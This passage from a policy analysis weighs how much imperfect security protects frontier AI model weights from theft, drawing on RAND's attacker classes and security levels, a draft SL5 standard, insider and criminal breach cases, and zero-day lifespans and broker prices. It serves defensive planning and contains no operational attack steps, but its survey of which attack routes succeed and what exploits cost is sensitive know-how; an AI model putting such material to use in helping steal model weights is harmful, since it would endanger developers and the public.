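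Criminal groups usually cannot train a frontier model either, but they may give up long before theft costs more than training. The group in the table gives up when theft costs $10 million. The standard is therefore too weak to deter some states and stricter than necessary for most criminals. It best suits well-funded rivals that have the chips and staff to build their own model.

Making theft cost more than training also becomes harder as training gets more expensive. Patel suggested that the leading models of 2023 had cost about $100 million each, and Amodei agreed that this was roughly the right order of magnitude. In RAND's framework, an OC4 operation costs at most $10 million. To make theft cost more than training in 2023, a developer would therefore have had to defeat every OC4 operation, which is more than RAND requires even at SL4.

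Patel then asked about training runs that might cost $10 billion within two or three years. Even an OC5 operation costs at most a tenth of that, so a developer of such a model would fail the standard if any operation in RAND's framework succeeded. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because RAND's budgets exclude the tools and footholds a state already has. Even so, a developer of a very expensive model could have excellent security and still fail the standard.

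### States that can afford almost any price

The main objection to the cost-raising argument is that a state that values the weights at tens of billions of dollars can pay any cost a company can impose. Suppose V for the top state in the table is $50 billion instead of $5 billion. To deter an attack with a 70% chance of success, the developer would have to raise the total cost above $35 billion. If the cost stayed at $300 million, the developer would have to push the chance of success below 0.6%, and no developer is close to doing either.

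Amodei's own expectations support the objection. He told Patel that as AI approached human-level ability, people would come to see it as incredibly valuable, so stealing a model would be like stealing nuclear missiles. If that value rises faster than developers can raise the cost of theft, the top states will have more reason to attack each year even as security improves.

According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the text of a talk, the United States spent more than $50 billion on intellectual property alone for the F-35 fighter, and China still stole many of the plans and designs. Its hackers first broke into some of the less secure companies in the project, then used that access to reach others. AI developers that store weights with cloud providers could face a similar problem, since a thief will look for the least secure company that holds a copy.

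The case shows that a state may go to great lengths for something this valuable. But the cost-raising argument is about quantities we can't learn from the case: how much the theft cost China, what else its hackers could have done with the time, and how many poorer states wanted the designs and could not get them.

The objection also does not apply to the other two attackers in the table, the criminal group and the mid-tier state, which still give up however much the weights are worth to someone else. Security would be worthless only if copies in their hands added little harm, and the impossibility argument depends on that assumption.

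Even the top state can't buy everything it needs to steal the weights, however much money it is willing to spend. It can't quickly hire a thousand people whose skills are years ahead of the public state of the art, or buy a foothold that takes years to build. If it can run five top-priority operations and its leaders rank the weights sixth, it won't try to steal them, no matter how far their value exceeds the cost in dollars. A developer can rely on this protection only while the state has higher priorities, and the weights will move up the list as models improve.

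A determined state can also try again. In the table, the top state has a 30% chance of failing on a single attempt. If it could make three independent attempts, its chance of failing every time would be only 2.7%. The independence assumption favors the attacker, because a failed attempt may lead the developer to close the route and look for others like it. If the state can return within weeks by another route, the extra security helps the developer very little, but if each failure loses the state access that took a year to build, it may not get the weights until the model is out of date.

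## The view that only security against top states counts

People who lean towards the threshold view accept that a top state may spend almost any amount to get a model's weights. They still want developers to build security good enough to stop that state, because anything less leaves the main danger in place.

### One rival that matters more than the rest

If a country leads a rival in AI because it has a model the rival lacks, it loses that lead if the rival steals the model. It then makes little difference that security kept out a hundred criminal groups. *AI Security Priorities* warns that such a theft could erase years of technological advantage.

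The loss would be greater if the model could do AI research. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automated research inside the company rather than from serving customers. A rival that stole such a model could use it to build a better one, so a single theft might also speed up the rival's research.

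A commenter on the forum post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* also thought that developers would need SL5 once AI made AI research ten times faster. If AI supplied ten times as much research labour but something else held progress back, the commenter still leaned towards SL5 but thought that stopping top states might not be the most important thing. Computing power is one possible bottleneck, and a rival with few chips would face it too.

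In her 2025 talk, Thiergart gave a reason for SL5 that would apply even if China had caught up and had little left to steal. A state could sabotage a competitor's models or training data just as automated research was accelerating, and the victim might never recover. The risk of sabotage makes SL5 more valuable, but it is separate from the risk of theft.

### A national sprint to SL5

The most detailed plan for reaching SL5 is *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on model weights. The essay, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls for a programme led by the White House and involving the defence, energy and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. It gives the agencies two to three years for the work.

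The programme has five parts:

- **Software.** The National Security Agency (NSA) would help companies to audit their code, and the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and prove mathematically that they behave as intended.
- **Hardware.** The government would share some of its technology for making equipment resistant to tampering, fund more secure AI chips, and trace where components come from.
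- **People.** Agencies would develop screening for staff with sensitive access, which may require changes to employment law. The nuclear industry already has a precedent.
- **Facilities.** The government would build small prototypes that can run models but not train them from scratch, followed by full-scale secure data centres.
- **Operations.** Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using zero-days, break-ins and insiders' passwords, and developers would have to fix the serious flaws they found.

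The data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo does not say how the government and companies would split the cost, or when the full-scale sites would open.

Developers could also use the prototypes as emergency storage for models that turn out to be dangerous only after training. Moving the weights there can't help if a state has already copied them, so this works best when the developer recognises the danger early.

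Nevo gives two reasons why companies will not do this alone. First, a company bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its systems. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. As evidence, Nevo cites Google DeepMind, which planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI, which had promised no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

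Those plans show how companies behaved when Nevo wrote, and OpenAI has since reportedly put more engineers on security. But a company can't change employment law or order the NSA to attack its systems, so parts of the sprint need the government no matter how willing companies become.

Nevo's aim is "optionality", which means having the tools for SL5 ready so that the country can deploy them quickly if AI becomes strategically important enough. Nevo does not ask developers to work at SL5 now, which avoids most of the disruption until then, though not the cost of preparing. Nevo also says each measure would help by itself, so the proposal does not depend on the pure threshold view.

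### The draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, has begun writing specifications for the top level. Its technical group has grown to about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The first draft, dated March 2026, contains 43 controls, which are specific safeguards that an organisation must put in place. They fall into ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. Thiergart and colleagues took the controls from a catalogue that the US standards agency NIST maintains and added guidance for AI developers.

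| Control | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration limit | Hardware caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights | A thief getting the whole file out in a useful time, even if nobody notices the attempt |
| Dual authorisation | Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights | One bribed or threatened employee acting alone |
| Diverse encryption | Two devices from different manufacturers encrypt each link between sites | A flaw in one manufacturer's product exposing the traffic |
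| Hardware separation | The AI chip, not its host server, controls access to the chip's memory | An intruder who controls the server reading the weights while the chip uses them |
| Shielded racks | Metal enclosures block electromagnetic signals | A spy recovering secrets from the signals that computers give off |

The draft leaves the exact data limit to each developer. For a one-terabyte file to take two years to steal, the developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 127 kilobits per second, or roughly 2,600 words of plain text. That might be enough for a research team but not for a service with millions of users. A thief who accepted a compressed, less accurate copy would need less time. The limit also would not stop someone from carrying the data out on a drive, so the draft combines it with guarded rooms and vetted staff.

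Thiergart and colleagues began with the measures that take years to put in place. A developer can change a password policy in a week but can't quickly add shielding to a finished building. Chip companies must design security features into a chip before manufacture, so a developer that wants them in 2028 has to ask well in advance. Some of today's commercial chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory, and the security claims for commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

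The draft also lists problems it does not solve. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Methods for detecting malicious training data do not work well enough against sophisticated attackers. If encrypted links between distant sites turn out to be insecure, developers may be unable to train one model across several data centres. Certification may mean little, since each company's own security chief would certify its buildings.

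The team has moved beyond the document and is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to *Guy*, a MATS profile of a researcher on the team.

### What "state-proof" means

The forum commenter who wanted SL5 originally called it "fully state proof security". Another commenter, jbash, replied that there was no such thing. The first commenter then dropped "fully" and defined the term to mean that a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80–90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. The commenter thought RAND's SL5 roughly met this standard.

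At first, jbash took "top-priority" to mean one of the three most important goals of the whole Chinese state, on a par with its survival. The first commenter explained that it meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, or OC5 in RAND's terms. jbash still didn't think anyone could reasonably expect to protect a file in use for two years.

In jbash's view, RAND had left out many standard espionage techniques. Drawing on experience in formal security work, jbash also predicted that developers would never accept the isolation or supply-chain rules, and would probably adopt a much weaker substitute and call it equivalent.

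Neither commenter had data on how often OC5 operations fail, so the 80–90% figure is a target rather than a measurement. The later draft standard gives each of them some support. Security staff from frontier developers helped write it, and it requires complete isolation from outside networks, which suggests that not all of them consider isolation absurd. But helping to design a secure facility is a much smaller commitment than moving a company's research into one. The draft also lists unsolved problems, including some that jbash would recognise.

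Even under the definition of the highest level, the chance of theft depends on how long the weights must be protected. If the yearly risk stays constant, an 80–90% chance of preventing theft for two years means a 5–11% chance of theft each year. That chance is only about 3–5% over six months, but 23–43% over five years. The first commenter expected that developers might soon need even stronger security, because a state could make an unprecedented effort to steal such a valuable model.

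Other descriptions of SL5 are also probabilistic. Thiergart and colleagues say that it "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, a weaker claim than an 80% chance. According to the Foresight Institute speaker profile *Lisa Thiergart*, the task force aims to make it more likely that developers are safe from state attacks by 2028.

Security is therefore a matter of degree on both the threshold view and the cost-raising argument, but the two differ on which levels of security provide most of the benefit.

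### Two return curves

The table uses invented figures to show how much of the total harm from theft a developer would prevent at each security level. In the first column of results, each of RAND's five attacker classes is assumed to cause a fifth of the harm. In the second, OC5 operations are assumed to cause 92% of it and each of the other classes 2%. In both columns, a security level stops 85% of thefts by the matching class and weaker ones, and none by stronger classes.

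| Level reached | Harm prevented if spread evenly | Harm prevented if mostly from OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 17% | 2% |
| SL2 | 34% | 3% |
| SL3 | 51% | 5% |
| SL4 | 68% | 7% |
| SL5 | 85% | 85% |

The returns rise steadily in the first case, so a developer at SL2 gains as much from its next step as from any later one. In the second case, they stay almost flat until SL5. The security measures work equally well in both cases, and only the source of the harm differs.

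The flat curve is more realistic if one rival state matters far more than anyone else, has enough chips to use what it steals, and can turn a stolen model into a lasting lead. It also fits better if weaker thieves could do little with the weights, perhaps because they already have an open model that is nearly as good. The steady curve is more realistic if a small group could use the model to kill many people, if many poorer states would misuse it, or if the rival lacks the computing power to benefit much.

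The curve is also flat only if SL4 is nearly useless against OC5 operations. RAND described its attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum, "not step changes", so security built for OC4 might well defeat some of the weaker OC5 operations. If SL4 permanently stopped a quarter of all OC5 operations, it would prevent about 30% of the harm in the second case instead of 7%.

The right curve can differ between models. For a model whose main danger is that it helps amateurs make known biological weapons, much of the benefit of security comes from keeping out ordinary criminals and terrorists. For a model that can automate AI research, keeping out rival states matters more. Anthropic drew a similar distinction in an earlier policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It initially required only ASL-3 security for models that could speed up AI research, but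 expected to need protection against states, especially if they sped it up dramatically. If the flat curve is right, the SL4 security that Anthropic now recommends for models able to replace top research teams would leave most of the danger in place.

If the flat curve is right and jbash is right that SL5 is out of reach, no achievable level of security does much to reduce the main danger. The threshold view then implies, like the impossibility argument, that developers cannot keep the weights from a top state, but it still gives no reason to publish them. Asked what to do instead, jbash favoured preparing for the consequences of theft but doubted that developers would, because they would first have to admit that their defences would probably fail.

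### SL5 includes the lower levels

A developer can't skip to SL5, even if that level provides most of the benefit. RAND's levels are cumulative, and the 43 controls in the draft standard cover only the measures that take longest to arrange. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards. Dual authorisation, for example, protects very little if a thief can steal both employees' passwords.

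The same is true of research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their five levels for protecting it on RAND's levels for weights, and concluded that developers can make meaningful improvements at every level. They thought developers could probably start on the first three today but might need government help with the top two. They also advised any developer that may eventually need the top levels to plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supply chains.

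This reply shows that work on SL3 is useful to a developer that intends to continue to SL5. Whether a developer gains much by stopping at SL3 still depends on the harm that weaker thieves could do. The reply also leaves open what to do first with a limited budget. Someone who believes in the steady curve would remove weights from staff laptops before paying for a shielded building, while someone who believes in the flat curve might order the building first because it takes years.

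Some work on the lower levels may not carry over to SL5. Thiergart thinks SL5 requires radically simpler systems, since every extra component gives an attacker another way in, so a developer may have to replace software it secured for SL3. She said in 2025 that the industry was probably about three years late. Even so, she was sure the effort would make it "a lot more expensive for adversaries to attack us", a benefit developers could get without reaching SL5.

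## How many kinds of attacker imperfect security keeps out

A developer at SL3 or SL4 cannot count on stopping the most capable states. The value of that security therefore depends on which other attackers it stops and what they could do with the weights.

### RAND's estimates for each class

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives the most detailed estimates of which attackers can carry out which attacks. Experts scored feasibility on a five-point scale in steps of 20 percentage points, from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). The table gives the ranges of scores for four of the 38 attack vectors.

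| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

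The attacker classes differ most on three vectors: getting an agent hired, using leverage over the organisation, and evading physical access controls. On each, OC1 to OC3 attackers have at most a 20% chance of success, while OC5 attackers have more than an 80% chance. The classes differ much less when the victim has been careless. An amateur has a 20–40% chance of exploiting a badly configured system, and a top state has a 40–60% chance.

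Counting across all 38 vectors shows how the classes compare overall.

| Class | Vectors with at least a 40% chance | Vectors with at most a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 3 | 28 |
| OC2 | 5 | 23 |
| OC3 | 19 | 9 |
| OC4 | 29 | 1 |
| OC5 | 36 | 0 |

The largest jump is from OC2, the lone hacker, to OC3, which covers organised criminals and insiders. This jump somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two classes, because RAND scored OC3 on each attack by whichever member of the class was best at it. One high score may come from an insider and another from a criminal syndicate, so it is possible that no single attacker has all 19 options.

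Nine attack vectors are nearly infeasible for attackers up to OC3, the level of criminal syndicates and insiders, but more feasible for states (the count in RAND's own text is eight). A developer that wants to stop only criminals and insiders can therefore skip some of the defences it would need against a state.

RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so none of these figures is the chance of stealing a model. A theft may take several such steps, and modest differences in the figures can then become large differences in the chance of theft. If, for example, a theft took four independent steps, an attacker with a 90% chance at each step would succeed about 66% of the time, one with a 70% chance about 24%, and one with a 30% chance less than 1%.

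The number of attackers also matters, because a developer that makes theft unlikely for any single attacker may still lose its weights to one of many. If 50 criminal groups each had an independent 2% chance of stealing a model, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 64%. Cutting each group's chance to 0.1% would reduce that to about 5%.

RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security, and added a specific defence only where the attack targeted that defence. The scores therefore describe what attackers could do before a developer adds the protections in dispute. They show that most attackers start with far fewer options than a top state, but not how many options SL3 or SL4 would remove.

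### How reliable the scores are

The experts gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's provisional scores, and then debated them at in-person workshops. RAND disregarded claims that a class of attackers could not carry out an attack if members of that class were known to have done so. This rule is sensible, but it tends to push scores up because one documented case can prove that an attack is feasible, while no public record can prove that it isn't.

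Experts gave similar answers about ordinary hacking but very different ones about attacks through spies, buildings or suppliers. The gap between top states and all other attackers is widest on three vectors that involve people or buildings, so the scores there are also the least certain.

RAND warned that its scores might be too low because experts don't know every method that states use. It also expected some attacks, including social engineering, to change very quickly. AI tools that help weak attackers may already have made some of the 2024 scores outdated.

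### Criminals and the Fireworks breaches

Ordinary criminals do break into AI companies. Fireworks, a Californian company that provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that a well-known criminal group carried out the breach Fireworks discovered on 6 October. The group stole billing information and credentials for other systems.

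On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they reached Fireworks' development machines, ran their own program there, and gained access to internal data, invoices and datasets. The breaches also affected customers of Notion, a workspace software company that used Fireworks to run open-weight models.

Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and its security may have been weaker than a frontier developer's. It also did not report losing any frontier model's weights. But the breaches show that criminals who want money can reach machines that engineers use to develop AI systems. RAND gave OC3 attackers a 60–80% chance of exploiting services or equipment that a company uses, and the second breach was an attack of this kind.

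OpenAI has also lost data through a supplier. In November 2025, hackers broke into Mixpanel, which analysed how developers used OpenAI's services, and exposed some of those developers' account information, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). The breach did not involve model weights. An AI company can limit this risk by keeping its weights away from suppliers that do not need them.

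A criminal group could sell stolen weights, demand a ransom, or offer a version of the model without safeguards. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that removing safeguards takes much less money and skill than training a new model, and may be hard for outsiders to monitor.

A market for stolen access to models already exists. Greig reported that Google's security researchers had described criminals hijacking companies' accounts with AI providers and reselling the access. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

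A group that only wants cheap use of a model has little reason to steal its weights, because with hijacked access the victim pays for the computing power. Stolen weights are worth more to a group that wants to do things a hosted model would refuse, or to keep using the model after the developer has closed its accounts.

### Insiders and the conviction of Linwei Ding

An employee can steal secrets without breaking in. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, this was the first US conviction for economic espionage involving AI. While still employed at Google, Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about its AI supercomputers to a personal account. He was also building AI companies in China and told investors in Beijing that he could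 reproduce Google's system.

Ding took know-how, not model weights. To use it, he still needed money, chips and engineers, which may be why he was talking to investors. Stolen weights are ready to use, but they are harder to carry away because the files are larger. If Ding's thousand documents averaged one megabyte each, they totaled one gigabyte, a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list several controls for research know-how that are relevant to Ding's case. At level 3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders, a developer installs data-loss prevention software to detect or block confidential files as they leave its systems. This would probably have caught Ding's uploads if it covered the route he used. Behaviour monitoring at the same level could have flagged an unusual number of copied files. Need-to-know rules, which start at level 2, might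 have limited what he could read, though they would not have caught him.

Developers can put these controls in place without reaching SL5. The controls work less well against someone who takes a little at a time, and no software can stop engineers from remembering how a system works. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could obtain know-how through some weaknesses, including exposed passwords and former employees who talk. Imperfect security therefore probably keeps more people from getting the weights than from learning the ideas behind them.

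A developer can also reduce the number of employees it has to trust with its weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo calculated that if 50 employees can copy the weights and each has a 98% chance of staying honest, the chance that at least one leaks them is almost two-thirds. Nevo doubted that any chief executive could be that confident in 50 people.

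With the same assumptions, cutting the group to five lowers the chance of a leak to about 10%. If copying also requires two of the five to cooperate, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.4%. These figures hold only if employees choose independently, which they may not if a state is bribing or threatening several of them. Still, both measures are part of SL3, and they make a lone insider much less dangerous.

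An insider who stole the weights could sell them to a company or a government, use them to start a business, or post them online out of conviction. Posting them online would be the most damaging for a developer that wanted to limit the model's spread.

### Terrorist groups and smaller states

RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, so SL3 should keep them out. Such a group would want help with an attack more than a way to compete with the developer, and a model that can provide that help is still dangerous after a better one comes out. Nevo made this point when Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights soon lose their value. He was most worried about someone using a model "to do something terrible", and did not care that the developer might have a more capable one a few months later.

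Keeping terrorists out is therefore worth more than delaying them, if the model can help them do something they could not do otherwise. If an open-weight model would help them just as much, they don't need to steal the closed one.

SL3 is much less likely to stop smaller states. RAND puts many foreign intelligence agencies in OC4, alongside the routine operations of the top powers. A country with a small economy can still have capable hackers. RAND cites a 2015 report that put North Korea's spending on cyber operations at roughly $400 million to $800 million. A developer would need SL4, rather than SL3, to plausibly claim that it had shut out everyone except China and Russia.

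A smaller state with stolen weights would have a model that it probably could not have trained itself. It could use the model to watch its citizens, spy on its neighbours or attack their computer systems. It might also put the model to ordinary economic use, particularly if foreign companies refused to sell it access. The harm would depend largely on the government. Someone who cares only about rivalry between the top powers may not think this harm matters much, but it could matter more than that rivalry to the state's neighbours and dissidents.

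### Attackers can buy what they lack

RAND's classes describe attackers' resources and skills, some of which can be bought. Commercial spyware companies sell governments tools for breaking into phones and other devices. A state with money but few expert hackers can use these tools to carry out attacks it could not have developed itself.

Export controls have not closed the spyware market. In 2013, dozens of countries agreed to restrict spyware exports under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and technology with military uses. Some states never joined, and others enforced the rules loosely. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank that mapped the market from 1992 to 2024, found that companies set up subsidiaries abroad to get around the controls. QuaDream, an Israeli company, reached the European market this way. Founders and staff also tend to move to new companies when an old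 one attracts scrutiny, so closing a company does not remove their skills from the market.

Counting attackers by class faces a serious objection, because an attacker could buy tools that undo the deterrent effect of better security. The mid-tier state in the earlier invented example gave up because the attempt cost $60 million, while a 15% chance at weights worth $200 million was worth only $30 million. If it could buy tools that raised its chance to 35% and added $5 million to the cost, the attempt would be worth $70 million and cost $65 million, so the state would attack.

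Buying a tool does not turn a smaller state into an OC5 attacker, however. A tool can help most with the vectors that depend on software flaws. Phone spyware, for example, may help an attacker spy on an employee, but it was not designed to take a terabyte of data from an isolated server. A tool is much less useful for placing an agent inside the company or getting someone past its guards, which are among the vectors where RAND found the widest gaps. OC5 operations also draw on access that a state has developed over decades.

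A spyware company might refuse to help steal model weights from a leading American developer, because it could face sanctions and lose investors. This offers only a little protection, since these companies have moved easily between countries.

The market therefore weakens SL3 more than SL4. Attackers can buy many of the digital skills that separate OC3 from OC4, and SL3 was not designed to withstand OC4. At SL4, isolated machines and limits on outgoing data leave fewer openings that a purchased tool alone could exploit.

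### Whether a stolen copy stays with the thief

Security that stops a hundred criminal groups achieves little if a state steals the weights and the criminals then get them from the state. Supporters of the impossibility argument can use this to defend their premise that other people's copies add little harm, but the defense works only if the weights spread soon and widely.

A state has good reasons to prevent that. If it publishes the weights, its rivals get them too, along with criminals and terrorists who may attack the state. The developer would also learn that someone had broken in, and might then find and close the route the state was using. Even a quiet sale carries some of these risks, because the buyer may talk or be caught with the file.

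Governments face a similar choice over the software flaws they discover. The Intercept (2017) explained that they have a stronger case for disclosing a zero-day when other countries or criminals are likely to find it too. If others probably won't find it, a government can justify keeping it secret for longer. By the same reasoning, a state gains most from hiding stolen weights while nobody else has an equally good model. Once others catch up, the state loses less by sharing the weights, but their spread also adds less to what others can already do.

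Some thieves would have reasons to share stolen weights anyway. A poor government might sell copies, and a government that had fallen behind in AI might publish a rival's model to damage the business of the company that trained it. A government might also give an ally a copy in return for intelligence or political support.

The weights could also spread against the thief's wishes, because other states would want to steal them and the thief's own employees could leak them. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and cites press reports of hacking tools stolen from the NSA and the CIA. If those agencies could not keep their own tools secret, a state that steals a model may not be able to keep it secret either.

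The risk grows as the state puts the model to use. Suppose each organisation holding a copy has an independent 10% chance per year of letting it escape. If only the spy service has a copy, the chance of an escape is 10% in the first year and about 27% over three years. If four companies also have copies, those chances rise to 41% and 79%. A state that wants large economic benefits from stolen weights will therefore find it hard to keep them secret. It could instead give companies access through a central service, but then it would have to secure that service much as the original developer did.

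The spread of a stolen copy therefore limits what partial security can achieve, but doesn't make it pointless. If the stolen copy had a 10% chance of escaping each year, there would be about a 73% chance that criminals still didn't have the weights three years after the theft, whereas an open release would give them the weights on the first day.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a record of attempted thefts, sorted by class of attacker. For each attempt, developers would report how far the attacker got, which defence stopped them, and their own security level at the time. If criminal groups often reached the weights at SL2 but almost never at SL3, the record would support the cost-raising argument. If they rarely tried to reach the weights, or got through at SL3 with tools they had bought, it would support the threshold view.

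Developers could share such a record through a trusted body that removed names and technical details. It would still have gaps, because companies notice clumsy attackers more often than skilled ones and may not know whether an intruder worked for a gang or a government. A record full of failed criminal attacks could mean that defences keep criminals out, or that nobody noticed the attackers who succeeded.

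Controlled tests avoid that problem because the testers know whether they got in. A developer could give ten experienced professionals several months and $1 million, the upper limit that RAND sets for OC3, and ask them to reach a dummy file stored like real weights. Twenty tests would cost at most $20 million, well below the reported cost of training GPT-4. If all twenty failed, the chance of success could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. That chance would be too high if many groups were trying, but the tests would be much better evidence than expert scores.

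Tests could also cover the spyware objection by letting only some teams buy tools. The spread of stolen copies is harder to study. Developers could search criminal markets for their own models, but if they found one, they would need to find out whether the seller stole it from them directly or got it from an earlier thief. Finding nothing would prove little, since a state could have stolen a copy and kept it secret.

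## What theft costs a state that can succeed

A state that can steal a frontier model must still commit people and tools to the theft and risk being punished for it. The cost-raising argument holds for top states only if these burdens are large enough to change what they do.

### What a state cannot quickly buy

Even top states can run only a handful of OC5 operations, partly because skilled people are scarce. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, said in Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* that finding exploitable flaws in the iPhone's software was now "a permanent and full-time job". Twenty years earlier, he said, a first-year student might have found such a flaw in a couple of hours.

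Agents inside AI companies are probably even scarcer. A state has to find someone who can pass a company's interviews and vetting, then wait for that person to gain access to something useful. An agent also works at only one company at a time, while a state can use one piece of software against many targets at once. If the company catches the agent, no competitor will hire them.

Zero-days are the only one of these resources with much public data on supply and price.

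### How long zero-days last

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits, or code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and came from a group of developers they call BUSBY. More than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown when the data ended.

Ablon and Bogart estimated from 127 of the exploits that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone else makes the flaw public. They needed a statistical model because many of the flaws were not yet public. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Exploits did not clearly last longer for any one type of flaw or software.

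In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws the developers had stockpiled. Once the developers had found a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to turn it into a working exploit, and 10% of exploits took more than 90 days.

These findings suggest that zero-days are less scarce than the cost-raising argument requires. A state could stockpile them over several years and expect most to keep working. Ablon and Bogart thought a few spares might be enough, and that any serious attacker "can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target".

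Brown, whose company Exodus sells exploits, disputed the long lifespan. He said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders also lasted only 1.4 years on average. A state that starts with ten exploits and loses them at a constant rate will have about nine left after a year if their average life is 6.9 years, but only about four if it is one year.

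If exploits stop working quickly, the state has to keep skilled people busy finding new flaws. But it also loses less when a defender discovers an exploit, because that exploit would soon have stopped working anyway.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out two other limits of the study: the dataset is small and may be unusual, and it records when flaws became public, not when a rival intelligence service found them in secret. The data also ended in 2016, before AI tools began to find flaws in large numbers. d'Antoine (2026) argues in *Introducing the Half-Day* that buyers must now assume a shorter life for exploits in software that AI models examine heavily.

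### What zero-days cost now

Exploit prices vary enormously between products. Underground sales to criminals are at the cheap end. In August 2026 the Russian outlet CNews published figures from the security company Bi.Zone, which put zero-days for corporate equipment at $50,000 to $100,000 or more and said prices had stayed stable. Phone exploits, which brokers buy from researchers and sell to governments and other customers, are at the expensive end. The broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a phone exploit in 2019 and up to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* lists Crowdfense's prices for other products. Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025) reported that a newer broker in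 the United Arab Emirates offered up to $20 million in August 2025.

| Exploit | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw in a web application | $500 to $10,000 | CNews |
| Zero-day in corporate equipment | $50,000 to $100,000 or more | CNews |
| Zero-day in the Chrome browser | Up to $3 million | SC Media |
| Zero-day in the iPhone's software | $5 million to $7 million | SC Media |
| Full phone break-in by text message, with no click by the victim | Up to $9 million | SecurityWeek |
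| Break-in to any phone by text message | Up to $20 million | Red Hot Cyber |

The brokers' figures are the most they say they will pay, and actual prices may be lower or higher. The Russian broker Operation Zero also offered $20 million, and its chief executive told reporters that competitors probably paid more than the prices on their outdated public lists, according to SecurityWeek. Dark Reading's *Receipt for €8M iOS Zero-Day Sale Pops Up on Dark Web* (2022) describes an apparent receipt from that year for a phone-hacking package from the spyware company Intellexa, priced at about €8 million. The price included data analysis, 100 further infections and a year's warranty, so it does not show what the exploit alone cost.

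The cheaper exploits may be more useful to a thief who wants model weights. One flaw in a company's network equipment can let an intruder in, and a second can give the intruder an administrator's powers. Exploits for both would cost roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at the lower prices, at most 2% of the budget RAND allows for an OC4 operation. A $9 million phone exploit would use most of that budget but less than 1% of an OC5 budget.

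Cheaper zero-days also seem to be in good supply. Bi.Zone tried to match zero-days advertised from January to October 2026 to flaws that had since become public. It could check 70% of the advertisements, and 77% of those had no public match by November, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). Some of these flaws may still be usable, but some sellers may have been lying. Attackers are certainly getting zero-days from somewhere, though. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's analysts saw attackers using 11 new ones a month in 2026, up from 8 a month in 2025, not counting any that went unnoticed.

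### Whether better defences raised the price

Phones offer the best evidence that they did. Apple has spent years making the iPhone harder to break into, and the prices that brokers offer for iPhone exploits have risen several times over. One broker, Zerodium, raised its top offer from $1.5 million to $2 million. Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* quotes a news report that interpreted the increase as a sign that demand was growing and reliable attacks were becoming harder. Alperovitch attributed the high prices to the small number of working exploits. Apple says its latest protections make such attacks "drastically more expensive", though it has an interest in saying so.

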